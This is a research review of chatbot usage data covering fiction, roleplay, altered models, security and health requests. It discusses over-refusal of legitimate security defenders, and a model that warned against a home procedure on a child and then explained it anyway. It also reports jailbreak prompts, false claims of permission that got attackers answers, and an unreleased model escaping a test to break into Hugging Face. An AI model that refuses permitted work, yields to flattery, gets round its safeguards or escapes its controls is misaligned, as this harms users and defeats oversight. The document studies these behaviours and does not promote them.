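Moderation flags probably undercount violence. The rate is 0.79% in Zhao's table, and 9,499 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, just under 1%, have a violence flag. Zheng's team describes the category as covering any text that depicts death, violence or injury, which would include most crime and war stories. Since a third of the English conversations in Zhao's collection are fiction, the true share there must be well above 0.79%. Zheng's examples of violent messages that the classifier missed include a horror scene in which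 a giant living glove crushes a fugitive.

Violence and sex also appear together. The permissive Vicuna-33B gave flagged answers in 6,721 conversations, of which 6,279 were flagged for sexual content and 1,237 for violence. Those counts add up to 795 more than the total, so at least 795 conversations, or nearly two thirds of the violent ones, had both flags.

Dark themes are also popular on services built for roleplay. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines descriptions of characters on Character.AI, where users chat with characters made by other users. One character, described as a lover who shouts at and slaps the user, had more than 23 million interactions, though these may come from a much smaller number of devoted users. In some descriptions, the user's task is to win the character's love despite the abuse.

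Restrictions seem to block sexual stories far more often than other dark ones. Using WildGuard to detect refusals, Deshmukh and colleagues found that the models refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. If those rates hold for all the story prompts in the collection, about 90% of the refused ones were explicit. The other prompts include violent stories without sexual content, so unless these are very rare, the models must have written most of them.

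A refusal rate doesn't measure everything a writer might object to. A model can accept a request for a brutal scene but soften the scene until nobody gets hurt, and a refusal detector would probably count that as an answer. We don't know how often this happened.

More than three quarters of the explicit prompts were not refused, even though they went to OpenAI's models. Some of the answers were surely tamer than the user wanted, but the number of explicit requests is still a poor measure of how many users were frustrated.

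### When a story is a cover for something else

Some requests for fiction are mainly requests for offensive text. Zeng and colleagues looked at messages that had been flagged as harassment but that their own word list had missed. Only 8% were abuse aimed at the chatbot, and most of the rest asked it to produce offensive text, including racist stories and jokes. Someone who asks for a racist story may want a story with a racist character, or may only want the slurs.

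"Pretended fiction" is mainly a worry when people ask for information. If a character in a story correctly explains how to make a dangerous drug, the reader can use the explanation outside the story. The user's motive matters less with erotica, because someone who doesn't care about the plot still gets only the text.

The most visible form of pretence in the logs is the ready-made prompt for getting round refusals. Zhao's team counted 9,845 copies of such prompts, and about two thirds were copies of just three, whose names indicate erotica. The most common one tells the model to play a character without restrictions and write an interactive explicit story. The character is there to get round refusals, but the user who pastes the prompt may sincerely want the story.

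Most of the revised story prompts don't try to override the model's rules. Deshmukh and colleagues labeled override attempts, and only 7% of the edits in their trees were made to prompts containing one. In 83% of the trees with an override attempt, it first appeared in the opening prompt, before the model had refused anything in that tree.

The way people revise erotica also suggests that they want it for its own sake. Among users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, explicit trees were 1.78 times as large as the others. They were still 1.54 times as large when the researchers kept only trees without any refusal, so users kept going even when the model had cooperated. Refusals may explain some of the overall difference, since 17% of sensitive prompts that followed a refusal were resends of the same text within two hours, compared with 8% after other answers.

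This is good evidence about erotica but much weaker evidence about dangerous information. About a quarter of the story prompts are not in any tree because the user never sent a similar one. Someone using a story to extract a single fact could be among these users, since they can get it by asking once. Their prompt would not be labeled an override attempt either, since a plain story premise can disguise the request without telling the model to ignore anything.

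Zheng's examples include a question about killing a neighbour and getting away with it, written as a passage for the model to continue. The wording could be the same whether it came from a crime writer, someone testing the model (which was common on that website), or someone who hated their neighbour.

Later messages sometimes show whether a user is interested in the story. Someone who asks what the detective does next probably is, while someone who drops the characters and asks for exact quantities probably isn't. Neither Gupta's team nor Deshmukh's sorted conversations this way, so there is no estimate of how many stories in WildChat were covers for something else. Even a careful reader would misjudge some conversations, because some novelists want accurate quantities.

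Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about the people who wrote the prompts. Some may have been writing with friends around a computer or preparing a tabletop game, and others may have wanted a private fantasy. Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers would have to ask the users.

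## What do people use roleplay services and less-restricted models for?

People appear to use roleplay services and less-restricted models mostly for games and stories in which the model plays a character. Much of this roleplay is romantic, and a smaller part is openly sexual. The sexual part is hard to measure because few conversations from these services are public, so researchers have relied on traffic records, character descriptions, forum posts and, in one case, badly secured servers.

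### Roleplay on OpenRouter

The largest source of data is OpenRouter, a service that lets customers use hundreds of models through a single account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. From May 2025, when the records began to include subjects, roleplay made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models handled, and programming another 15% to 20%. On ChatGPT, by comparison, games and roleplay made up 0.4% of messages.

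Across open-weight and proprietary models, nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were labeled as roleplaying games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content. Roleplay made up 52% of open-weight models' tokens, so if their mix was the same, adult roleplay made up about 8%.

The true share could be higher, because people may prefer open-weight models especially for adult roleplay. In late 2025, open-weight models handled about 58% of all roleplay tokens. Even if they had handled all the roleplay labeled adult, it would have made up 27% of their roleplay tokens (15.4 ÷ 58) and 14% of all their tokens.

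The labels are rough. OpenRouter ran a Google text classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and answers, and the research team saw only the resulting categories, not the conversations. The sample came from customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Customers with embarrassing conversations had a reason to decline, so the sample may underrepresent adult content.

The classifier also read only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, roughly 170 words. A roleplay prompt often opens with a description of the characters and setting that can be longer than that. The classifier would probably still label a story as a game if it turned sexual in its fiftieth message.

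It is also unclear what the adult label covers. The paper puts all adult text under roleplay, so an erotic story without roleplay would count toward the 15.4%. In the web version, Aubakirova and colleagues list adult content as a separate category but give the same figure for its share of roleplay. The 8% is best read as a rough guide to how much adult text open-weight models handled on OpenRouter.

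### Long sessions and low prices

Token counts are a poor guide to the number of users, because long conversations use far more tokens than short ones. A language model doesn't remember earlier messages by itself, so the software normally resends the whole conversation with each new message.

Suppose every message and every answer is 100 tokens long. The first exchange uses 200 tokens. The tenth uses 2,000, because the model rereads the previous nine exchanges. A session of 10 exchanges uses 11,000 tokens in total, and a session of 100 exchanges uses 1,010,000, or about 92 times as many. In practice the growth slows when a conversation gets too long and the software drops the oldest messages.

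Roleplay sessions vary widely in length. *PIPPA* (Gosling and Dale, 2023) contains 25,940 conversations donated by Character.AI users. The median conversation has 10 turns, the mean is 40, and the longest has 11,491, so the shorter half of the conversations contains at most 12% of all turns. If sessions on OpenRouter are similar, a small number of heavy users could account for most of the roleplay tokens.

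Roleplay's lead over programming on open-weight models would probably be even larger if measured in requests rather than tokens. Programming requests on OpenRouter are three to four times as long as general ones, largely because they include so much code.

The number of people behind the roleplay is unknown, because many of OpenRouter's customers are developers and one account may belong to an app with thousands of users. A single account can also distort the totals. Aubakirova and colleagues traced a spike in the use of software tools, another of their measures, largely to one big customer.

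The team suggests that open-weight models attract roleplayers partly because content filters restrict them less. The team didn't test this, and price is another plausible reason. DeepSeek V3, a popular open-weight model, cost an average of $0.39 per million tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1.94. The 100-exchange session in the example would cost about 40 cents with DeepSeek and nearly $2 with Claude, a difference that adds up for someone who plays every evening.

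Price was only weakly related to usage in general. A model 10% cheaper than another had 0.5% to 0.7% more use. But this comparison covers models of very different quality, and businesses as well as hobbyists, so it is weak evidence about roleplayers.

Roleplayers also used proprietary models, which handled about 70% of roleplay tokens in May 2025 and still handled 42% late in the year. Fewer restrictions, lower prices and better open-weight models could each explain the decline. Open-weight models aren't necessarily less restricted, because the companies that release the major ones usually train them to refuse some requests too.

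### Characters on Character.AI

PIPPA is one of the few public collections of real roleplay with a chatbot. Some older collections that Gosling and Dale list contain roleplay between people, such as 25,000 sessions of *Dungeons & Dragons* on the chat service Discord.

The donors came from the community around PygmalionAI, a group that wanted chats to train its own roleplay models. They exported their conversations with a script and could keep them out of the public release. The most common labels among the 1,254 characters are anime, fantasy and action, which Gosling and Dale attribute to the community's tastes.

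The PIPPA paper gives no count of sexual conversations, and donors may have held back their most private ones. Still, some Character.AI users cared enough about an alternative to share their chats with strangers. Gosling and Dale don't mention restrictions as a reason for donating, and some donors may just have wanted a free model of their own.

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* covers far more of the site. The researchers collected 5.76 million character descriptions written by 337,863 users, then analysed 1,468 of the most popular characters and a random sample of 1,000.

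| What the description contains | Most popular characters | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| An intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| A clearly non-intimate relationship | 5% | 6% |
| An imbalance of power | 26% | 16% |
| Violence or abuse | 22% | 12% |
| An obsessive or otherwise unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| A character from an existing work, such as a game or show | 39% | 57% |
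| A school or other educational setting | 20% | 14% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |

The "intimate" category is broad, covering secret crushes and flirtatious characters as well as husbands and girlfriends. The 63% therefore shows that romance is popular on Character.AI, but it can't be compared with the 15.4% for adult content on OpenRouter.

Many of the characters resemble those in romance novels, such as a celebrity who employs the user as an assistant, a Romanian prince and numerous mafia bosses. Among the popular characters' descriptions that mention gender, 87% include at least one man. The researchers contrast this with earlier accounts of chatbots as mostly female.

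Unequal, obsessive and violent relationships are all more common among the popular characters than in the random sample, which suggests that users like them. This evidence is limited because the researchers couldn't read the chats. A character's description shows what its creator wanted, but the conversations may have been quite different.

The descriptions may also understate interest in explicit content, because Character.AI blocked some words there and a creator who wanted sexual roleplay could not always ask for it openly.

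### Too much sexual content and too little

The same team read 2,078 posts from Reddit communities about Character.AI. Some users complained that characters made unsolicited advances, even in family scenes. One wanted a love story to develop gradually, but the character proposed marriage after a single compliment. Another user, who found descriptions of sexual coercion distressing, posted such a scene with a warning for others who felt the same.

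*Caught in a Mafia Romance* reports, without giving counts, that complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. Character.AI had tightened its filters over the years, and they sometimes cut an answer off halfway. One user reported that they now blocked even cuddling and kissing. Some users asked how to get around the filters.

Many users also believed that the filters had made the characters duller. One described a favourite character that had gone from adventurous to passive and forgetful. Looser rules might not fix this, because a change of model could have caused it instead.

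Reddit posts are a biased sample of opinion, since people who are happy with a filter have little reason to write about it. Character.AI also accepted users from age 13 at the time, and did not announce plans to exclude everyone under 18 until October 2025. Some of the complaints therefore probably came from minors, and those complaints don't justify looser rules.

The researchers suggest letting users hide intimate characters or filter them by tag, as readers can on the fan fiction site Archive of Our Own. This could spare some people unwanted romance without taking it away from adults who enjoy it. But a tag would not stop a supposedly platonic character from making advances, one of the main complaints.

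The team also warns that people may move to less regulated services if Character.AI restricts its characters too much. This is plausible, but the study has no figures on how many users left or where they went.

### When Replika removed erotic roleplay

Replika, an app that gives each user one customised companion, removed erotic roleplay in February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. *Me and My Bot* (Fabes, 2026) describes how users flooded Reddit with posts about grief and betrayal. The Replika forum's moderators posted suicide prevention resources. Within weeks, the company began to restore the feature for some users.

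The reaction is good evidence that some people cared deeply about what they had lost, but it is harder to tell how much of their distress was about sex. Replika's chief executive later acknowledged that after the update the companion's personality was gone, and so was the user's "unique relationship" with it. Someone who saw the companion as a partner might have been just as upset by an update that changed its personality but kept the erotic roleplay.

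Fabes gives no figures for how many users had taken part in erotic roleplay, complained or cancelled a subscription. The company's reversal suggests that the numbers were large enough to matter to the business, or that users' distress was serious enough to alarm the company. The episode is also better evidence about removing a feature than about never offering it, because people who have never had an erotic companion are unlikely to grieve for one.

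### Why sexual roleplay is rare in Reddit posts

Sexual roleplay looks like a minor interest in Fabes's data. He collected 5,504 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI companions, and three language models sorted them by topic. In 970 posts, users wrote mainly about their relationship with their own companion. Of these, 452 were mainly about companionship or emotional support, 445 about romance, and 73 (7.5%) about sexual roleplay.

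Fabes takes this as evidence against the popular idea that AI companions are mainly sexual outlets, but limits the claim to what people write about in public. Some of the communities ban explicit posts, and users may be more willing to tell strangers about a companion's kindness than about sex.

The method also lowers the figure. Each post could have only one main topic, so a post about a loving relationship that included a lot of erotic roleplay would count as romance or companionship. Fabes found the posts by searching for 21 terms, none of them sexual, such as "soulmate" and "my Replika".

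Posts about restrictions are especially likely to be missing from the 73. The models classified complaints about company policy under technical topics and had a separate category for storytelling and roleplay, so a complaint about a new filter might not be among the 970 relationship posts. Fabes also excluded the forum of JanitorAI, another roleplay service, because it is an official company forum.

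The sorting was also not very reliable. All three models agreed on the topic of only 49% of the posts, which is a particular problem for a category this small. The 7.5% is a reasonable estimate of how often these users make sexual roleplay the subject of a post about their relationship, but a poor estimate of how many of them engage in it.

### Prompts from exposed servers

UpGuard (2025), a security company, found prompts from people who, unlike Reddit posters, probably didn't know others could see what they wrote. In March 2025 it looked for servers running llama.cpp, a free program for using open-weight models on one's own hardware. About 400 were open to the internet, and 117 of these exposed users' prompts.

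Most of the 117 servers were not in regular use. Fifty showed a standard test question about physics, and 44 had no prompt. The three servers with by far the longest prompts were each running elaborate erotic roleplay with a different model.

UpGuard recorded the prompts on two of these servers once a minute for 24 hours. It collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios, and one scenario accounted for 150 of the messages. Five of the scenarios involved minors, a category that remains prohibited.

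WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) adds that the messages were in five languages and the character descriptions were hundreds of words long. WIRED describes only two of the three servers as overtly sexual. The data contained no usernames, and UpGuard could not identify the services. UpGuard's head of research thought individuals, not companies, were probably running them.

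These 952 messages are some of the most direct evidence of what people do with a less-restricted model in private, but the sample is tiny. Without usernames, nobody can tell whether the messages came from ten people or several hundred. Llama.cpp appeals to hobbyists, and only those who had set it up carelessly could be in the data. UpGuard also counted about 20,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a similar program, but these don't reveal prompts in the same way, and people may use them quite differently.

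### The supply of altered open-weight models

People can also download open-weight models that someone else has altered to refuse less. Among models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 altered models and another 8,164 compressed copies, which need less memory and can run on home computers. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies.

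People published about 89 newly altered models a month before a tool that automates the alteration came out in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool made these models much easier to produce, so the increase doesn't mean that nearly four times as many people wanted to use them.

The team also searched GitHub, a website for sharing code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an altered model. General chatbots made up 37%, security tools 16% and document-processing programs another 16%. Only 92 applications, or 5.6%, were for sexual roleplay or storytelling. The researchers used a language model to classify the applications, and it labeled a quarter of them malicious, but nobody checked its accuracy.

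The 5.6% is a share of applications, and each application counts once, whether it has one user or a million. It therefore doesn't measure how much people use altered models for sex, and people can write erotica with a general chatbot too. Developers may also choose an altered model for convenience. About 30% of the applications use the Dolphin family of models, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to Dolphin's easy availability through Ollama.

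Some companies charge for access to less-restricted models. Venice.ai paid Dolphin's creator to make an altered model for it. The company sells access to a general "uncensored" model at $0.20 per million input tokens and to one for roleplay at $0.50, so it evidently expects people to pay for them. The higher price for roleplay may only mean that the model costs more to run. The study includes no sales figures.

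Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 altered models and found that they complied with an average of 80.0% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. The requests concerned topics such as election disinformation and crime, so the results don't show how much more often altered models comply with requests for erotica or violent fiction, which may be what many people want from them.

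Download counts are a better measure of interest than the number of models. The preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports 43.1 million downloads for 8,608 repositories (pages for downloading models) as of September 2025. By comparison, a single ordinary open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million.

These downloads don't show how many people use altered models. One person may download the same model several times, for example on a new computer or cloud server, and a company can download a model once and offer it to thousands of customers. Sokhansanj's search terms also included "roleplay", so the total may include roleplay models whose makers didn't try to remove refusals. Download figures were missing for about a tenth of the repositories.

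Many models can also be available but rarely used. Compressed models made up 47.5% of the repositories in the preprint but only 10.1% of the downloads. Many of the 8,164 copies that 10a Labs counted may have hardly any users.

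## What do people ask about computer security, and which requests are refused?

Some applications that use altered models are security tools, but security is a minor subject in ordinary conversation logs. Only about 1% of WildChat prompts concern it, and most of those are harmless questions. The strongest complaints about refusals come from a much smaller group, the people who defend computer systems, because much of their work looks like an attack.

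### Security questions in WildChat

For *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Kim, Wu and colleagues started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations and excluded any labeled toxic. They treated each English user message as a separate prompt, then removed exact duplicates, prompts longer than 7,000 characters, and prompts that opened with a familiar attempt to override the model's rules. This left 1.7 million prompts.

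Two language models then checked whether each prompt was about digital security or privacy, and a third broke ties. They picked out 14,727 prompts, or 0.9%. On a test set that the researchers had labeled by hand, 98% of the models' picks were right, but the models found only 86% of the relevant prompts, so the true share is probably closer to 1%.

Another model sorted the prompts into nine categories, often putting one prompt in several:

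- network and system security (4,847)
- application and data security (4,552)
- system compromise and exploitation (3,147)
- account and authentication management (2,442)
- data privacy and ethics (2,239)
- social engineering, such as scams and phishing (1,960)
- emerging technologies (1,132)
- platform policy and enforcement (377)
- online harassment and safety (336)

The researchers read 50 prompts from each category and grouped all 450 into themes to find out what people wanted. Equal samples give the small categories too much weight. Platform enforcement, where many users wanted help with a banned account, counted for as much as network security, which is 13 times as large. The last column of the table corrects for this by weighting each category by its size. The correction is approximate because the categories overlap.

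| Theme | Typical request | Share of the 450 | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain a concept or answer an exam question | 33.3% | 38% |
| The user's own situation | Write an appeal against an account ban | 20.9% | 13% |
| Writing and building | Draft a text about security or help build a tool | 13.8% | 17% |
| Defensive action | Check whether a website is safe | 11.8% | 14% |
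| Questions about the chatbot | Reveal its instructions or explain its privacy rules | 10.2% | 9% |
| Harmful or offensive requests | Help get into a system without permission | 6.9% | 6% |
| Unclear | | 3.1% | 3% |

The sample contains only 31 harmful or offensive requests, so the weighted share could plausibly be from about 4% to 8%. Eleven of the 31 came from the system compromise category. None came from the 100 prompts about network and application security, the two largest categories.

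Nine of the 31 requests targeted a person, such as by asking how to gather information about someone without their knowledge. Another nine were about attacking computer systems, and six were about getting round the rules of a platform or organisation. The other seven involved preparing for something harmful or avoiding the consequences. This definition of harm is broad enough to include a request from an employee who wants to use a private browsing mode that the company has disabled, which may break a workplace rule but is not hacking.

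Some users gave respectable-sounding reasons for their requests. One asked for a long list of browser exploits (ways to take advantage of software flaws) and said a security team wanted to fix the flaws. Another wanted to build a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, for "educational purposes".

The share of harmful requests may be higher in WildChat as a whole. The toxic label mainly covers abusive, violent and sexual text, so excluding those conversations probably removed more threats than politely worded requests for malware. But Kim and colleagues also told their models to skip both attempts to override a chatbot's rules and coding requests that did not mention a security concern, and someone who wanted help with an attack might well have used either.

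The study doesn't show which of these requests the chatbots refused. The researchers set aside WildChat's answers because they came from outdated models.

### Why attackers and defenders ask for the same things

Many security requests are dual-use, meaning that the answer would serve both legitimate and harmful ends. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities. The code's owner needs the results to fix it, but someone who has stolen the code can make the same request, word for word, and use the same results to plan a break-in.

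Defenders sometimes need a working exploit too. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent flaw may be unreachable, or matter only in a rare configuration. A controlled attack shows how urgent the repair is, and repeating it afterwards shows whether the repair worked. But someone else could use the same code for a real attack.

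Some requests are easier to judge from their technical content. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on Windows and one on a Cisco network device. Standard lists of attack techniques classify them identically. But ordinary Windows software often starts automatically, while there are fewer legitimate reasons to set this up on the network device, where an intruder is also harder to detect. The researchers therefore propose weighing how much of an attack the answer would perform, the possible damage, the expertise involved, the benefit to defenders and how often legitimate users make the request.

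This approach helps most with requests that defenders rarely make. It helps less with the codebase scan, which defenders often request and attackers can also use. Linder's team acknowledges that an attacker can also evade it by dividing a job into small, innocent-looking requests.

### Refusals in a student competition

The most detailed figures on how often models refuse defenders' requests come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations, each with one request and one answer, and found 291 refusals (12.2%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests it received, GPT-4o refused 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%.

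The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained any of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. These percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained one of the words and that the models refused about 37 of them. Nearly nine in ten refusals were therefore of requests with none of the words.

The models' refusals seem to have depended on more than whether a request contained attack words or mentioned authorization. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier that used the meaning of the whole request ranked a refused request above an answered one about 83% of the time. One that used only the attack words and any mention of authorization did so 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

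Refusal rates also varied by task. They were 43.8% for system hardening, 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis. The rate for hardening is surprising, because making a system's configuration more secure is among the most defensive kinds of security work. The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so 43.8% could be as few as 7 refusals out of 16.

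The method of detecting refusals may explain part of the pattern. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any phrase from a set list. The list includes obvious phrases such as "I can't help", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware or firewall settings. Most of the wrongly counted answers may therefore be about the same subjects that appear to attract refusals.

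Three authors checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35% as refusals, while the program classed 50% of the same answers as refusals. The two classifications matched for 80% of the answers. So 35 of the 100 answers that the program classed as refusals were not refusals, and it missed 5 refusals among the other 100.

The published rates aren't necessarily upper bounds, although Campbell and colleagues conclude that they are. The program found refusals in only 12.2% of the full data, so the 200 answers can't be an ordinary random sample of it. If the program made errors at the same rates in the full data, about 100 of its 291 refusals were wrong, and it missed about 100 real ones. These errors would nearly cancel out, leaving the overall rate close to 12%.

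The overall rate is therefore more reliable than the comparisons between tasks or words, which depend on where the errors occurred. Besides flat refusals, the rate includes soft refusals, such as advice to consult a professional, and answers that gave only generic guidance.

Some of the refusals may have been justified. The competition was legitimate, but the models could not verify that a request came from it, and some requests were not defensive. The only refused request the paper quotes was for a program that tries default passwords on every web application on a network, to train competitors. A provider could reasonably have prohibited that in 2024.

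### When users say they have permission

Stating a legitimate purpose did not seem to help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests with a sign of authorization and 11.6% of those without one. The signs included the name of the competition and "blue team", the usual term for defenders, but also vaguer phrases such as "our network".

Based on these percentages, about 110 to 140 requests had such a sign, and 25 to 30 of them were refused. The difference is probably too large to be chance, but it could have other causes. Students may have mentioned the competition mainly when they knew a request would look suspicious. The highest refusal rate in the study, 50% for requests with both an attack word and a sign of authorization, is based on only about 10 requests.

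To separate the effect of the authorization statement from that of the task, Campbell's team used a language model to remove the signs of authorization and submitted the requests again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team seems to have reworded only the requests that the models had refused the first time, so the rate could not have gone up. Some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try by chance, even without any change. The team reports no comparison with unchanged requests, and only about 10 requests got a different result.

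Anyone can claim to have permission, so these statements were weak evidence of it, whether or not the models really penalised them. Such a claim is useful evidence only if honest users make it more often than attackers do.

Suppose 95 defenders and 5 attackers ask for the same exploit. If a fifth of each group claims to have permission, the claims come from 19 defenders and 1 attacker. Attackers make up 5% of the people who claim permission, the same as their share of everyone who asked, so the model can't use the claim to distinguish attackers from defenders. If all 5 attackers learn to make the claim, they make up 5 of the 24 people who make it, or 21%. The claim is then a reason for more suspicion, even though about four in five of the people who make it are telling the truth.

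Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, describes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' computers. Programs such as Claude Code and Cursor had saved the logs there. Most of the time, the attackers told the model that they were allowed to do what they were asking, and it complied. The article gives no counts, and the logs come only from attackers who didn't delete them.

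This is consistent with the competition results. Even when the students' requests had a sign of authorization, the models answered 78% of them. Models could be more likely to refuse when someone claims permission, and most attackers who claim it could still get an answer.

Models can rely heavily on what users say about themselves. Linder's team found that three leading models refused a request to copy files of passwords and keys from cloud storage and delete the activity records, but complied when the same request had a different introduction. The refused version apparently stated a malicious purpose, which a real attacker would have no reason to mention. A model can't check a person's identity or employer from the conversation alone, so Anthropic and OpenAI now offer verification to security professionals, who then get fewer refusals.

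### Refusals by 2026 models

All the models in the competition study date from 2024, so its 12% refusal rate is not current. There does not seem to be a comparable measurement for newer models.

The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who gave 270 of the WildChat prompts to five models, ten times each. All 270 asked for advice or information, and three language models scored the answers against a checklist for each prompt. GPT-5.5 averaged at least 7 out of 10 on 98% of the prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 94% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%. The open-weight models reached that average less often, Qwen 3 on 77% of the prompts and Llama 4 on 47%.

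A refusal would meet few of the requirements for an ordinary question, so the three commercial models can't have consistently refused many of those questions. The researchers read the lowest-scoring answers and found that the most common problem was factual error.

The test could still have missed some over-refusals. Its checklists give a model credit for refusing requests that seem harmful, including some that a provider might allow. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the checklists and the researchers edited them, so any excessive caution common to both models could have ended up in the final versions. The scoring models also differed on what a model should refuse. When Llama 4 answered prompts about getting around platform restrictions, GPT-5.5 flagged 5 of 10 answers and Claude flagged only 1.

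The test also left out coding requests, so it included little of the work where professionals complain about restrictions. Someone asking about WhatsApp's privacy settings is unlikely to face the same restrictions as someone analyzing malware.

Professionals describe more serious problems. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts WildChat's chatbots. Hugging Face's security team had to investigate 17,600 log entries. According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), the team asked Claude Opus and Claude Fable to analyse the attack commands and exploits, but the models largely refused. The team switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers.

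Bianco (2026) adds in *The safety penalty* that the change delayed the response. Unlike ordinary logs, this case documents both the move to a less-restricted model and the reason for it, which was clearly defensive. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because it works with open-weight models every day.

Smaller jobs can run into the same problem. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy ways to improve a product's security. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped it. People in the security industry told InternetUA that the same request could be answered in full one day and refused another, even after the user had passed verification.

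These accounts show that current models still refuse some legitimate defenders, but not how often. People are more likely to write about a refusal than about a routine answer, and several of the critics work for companies that sell security products. Bianco advises security teams to record how often their models refuse, and publishing those records would be a good start toward measuring the rate.

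People also move to local models for reasons other than refusals. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the security company Crowdfense, told InternetUA that his colleagues use local systems to look for vulnerabilities so that the findings never leave the company. An unknown flaw can be worth millions of dollars, and a leak could let criminals use it before anyone has fixed it.

Bianco thinks refusals are becoming a bigger problem because the newest models are better at hacking but more tightly restricted. Providers are also under pressure to keep safeguards strong. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June 2026, partly because of a report that users could bypass the models' safeguards, according to OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers*.

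Both Bianco and techtipsy argue that these restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage, because attackers can choose models that don't refuse. This is true of some attackers. Biasini describes one who gave up on a restricted model and finished the task with an uncensored one. But many of the attackers in the Talos logs still used the big commercial services, so refusals there could hinder them. In practice, the refusals accomplished little. One model eventually objected to helping someone who ran attacks that flood websites with traffic, but the attack tools were already finished.

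## What do people ask about health, and do restrictions get in the way?

People ask chatbots about health far more often than about computer security, and models rarely refuse to answer health questions. Restrictions matter mainly in a few sensitive areas, such as eating disorders and mental health crises. One leading model released in 2026 also refused many exam questions about biology and disease.

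### How many people ask

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) put health care at more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages in January. About 200 million people, a quarter of the service's regular users, asked about it each week. By July, OpenAI put that number at over 300 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health* (2026). These totals include questions about paperwork as well as medicine. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports 1.6 to 1.9 million questions a week about health insurance.

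The best independent figures come from Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of American adults shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the conversations, more than any of the other 27 subjects. The high share doesn't come only from a few heavy users, since 49% of the panel had at least one conversation in which health was a main or secondary subject.

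A broader count at Rutgers found that 22% of conversations involved health. Without the fifth of those that are about emotional support, the share is about 18%. The rest of the gap probably comes from conversations where health was a side issue. Even these figures could be too low, because the panel members volunteered, and people with an embarrassing illness may have been less willing to share their chats.

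### What people ask in HealthChat-11K

*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) introduces HealthChat-11K, a set of health conversations drawn from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers first removed conversations that were not in English or had been labeled toxic. A language model then removed those that were not about health, along with fiction, school assignments and sexual content, which left about 37,000. A stricter round of filtering reduced this to 16,000. Removing duplicates and mostly off-topic conversations left about 11,000 conversations with 25,000 user messages.

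HealthChat-11K contains only about 1% of the English conversations it was drawn from, a tenth of the share at Rutgers. Strict filtering explains part of the difference, and the two source logs come from research websites that attracted many programmers and fiction writers. HealthChat-11K is therefore useful for studying how people ask about health, but not for measuring how often they do.

The messages were short, averaging 24 tokens, and 55% of the conversations contained only one message. The most common subjects were general health, mental health, and diet and nutrition. Users mostly wanted information, especially about treatments and lifestyle. In conversations about mental health, they were more likely to begin by describing their problem.

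People often leave out important context. One user asked how to lower a lab result and only later mentioned that a clinician had told them it was genetic and they couldn't change it. Paruchuri's team doesn't report how often this happens. The team identified missing context from details that users added later, so it couldn't detect any in the 55% of conversations that ended after one message.

The team found that about 23% of messages asking for a treatment recommendation are leading questions, in which the user asks whether a particular drug will work for a condition instead of asking what would work best. Many of these are sensible. Two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions, and each judged roughly a third to be about an inappropriate treatment, but both objected to the same question in only 18 cases. The share judged inappropriate is therefore 48% if one clinician's objection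 is enough and 24% if both must object.

Leading questions matter because models tend to agree with users. In one conversation, a parent wanted to perform a procedure on their child at home. The model correctly said that only a professional should do it, but then explained how.

HealthChat-11K can't show how often models refused, because it analysed only the users' messages. It excluded the models' answers because many came from outdated models. Some users pretended to be clinicians to get fuller advice, which suggests that they had met or expected resistance. But only 2% of conversations contain disagreement or negative emotion from the user, which is weak evidence that refusals were rare, since people who were refused could have left without complaining.

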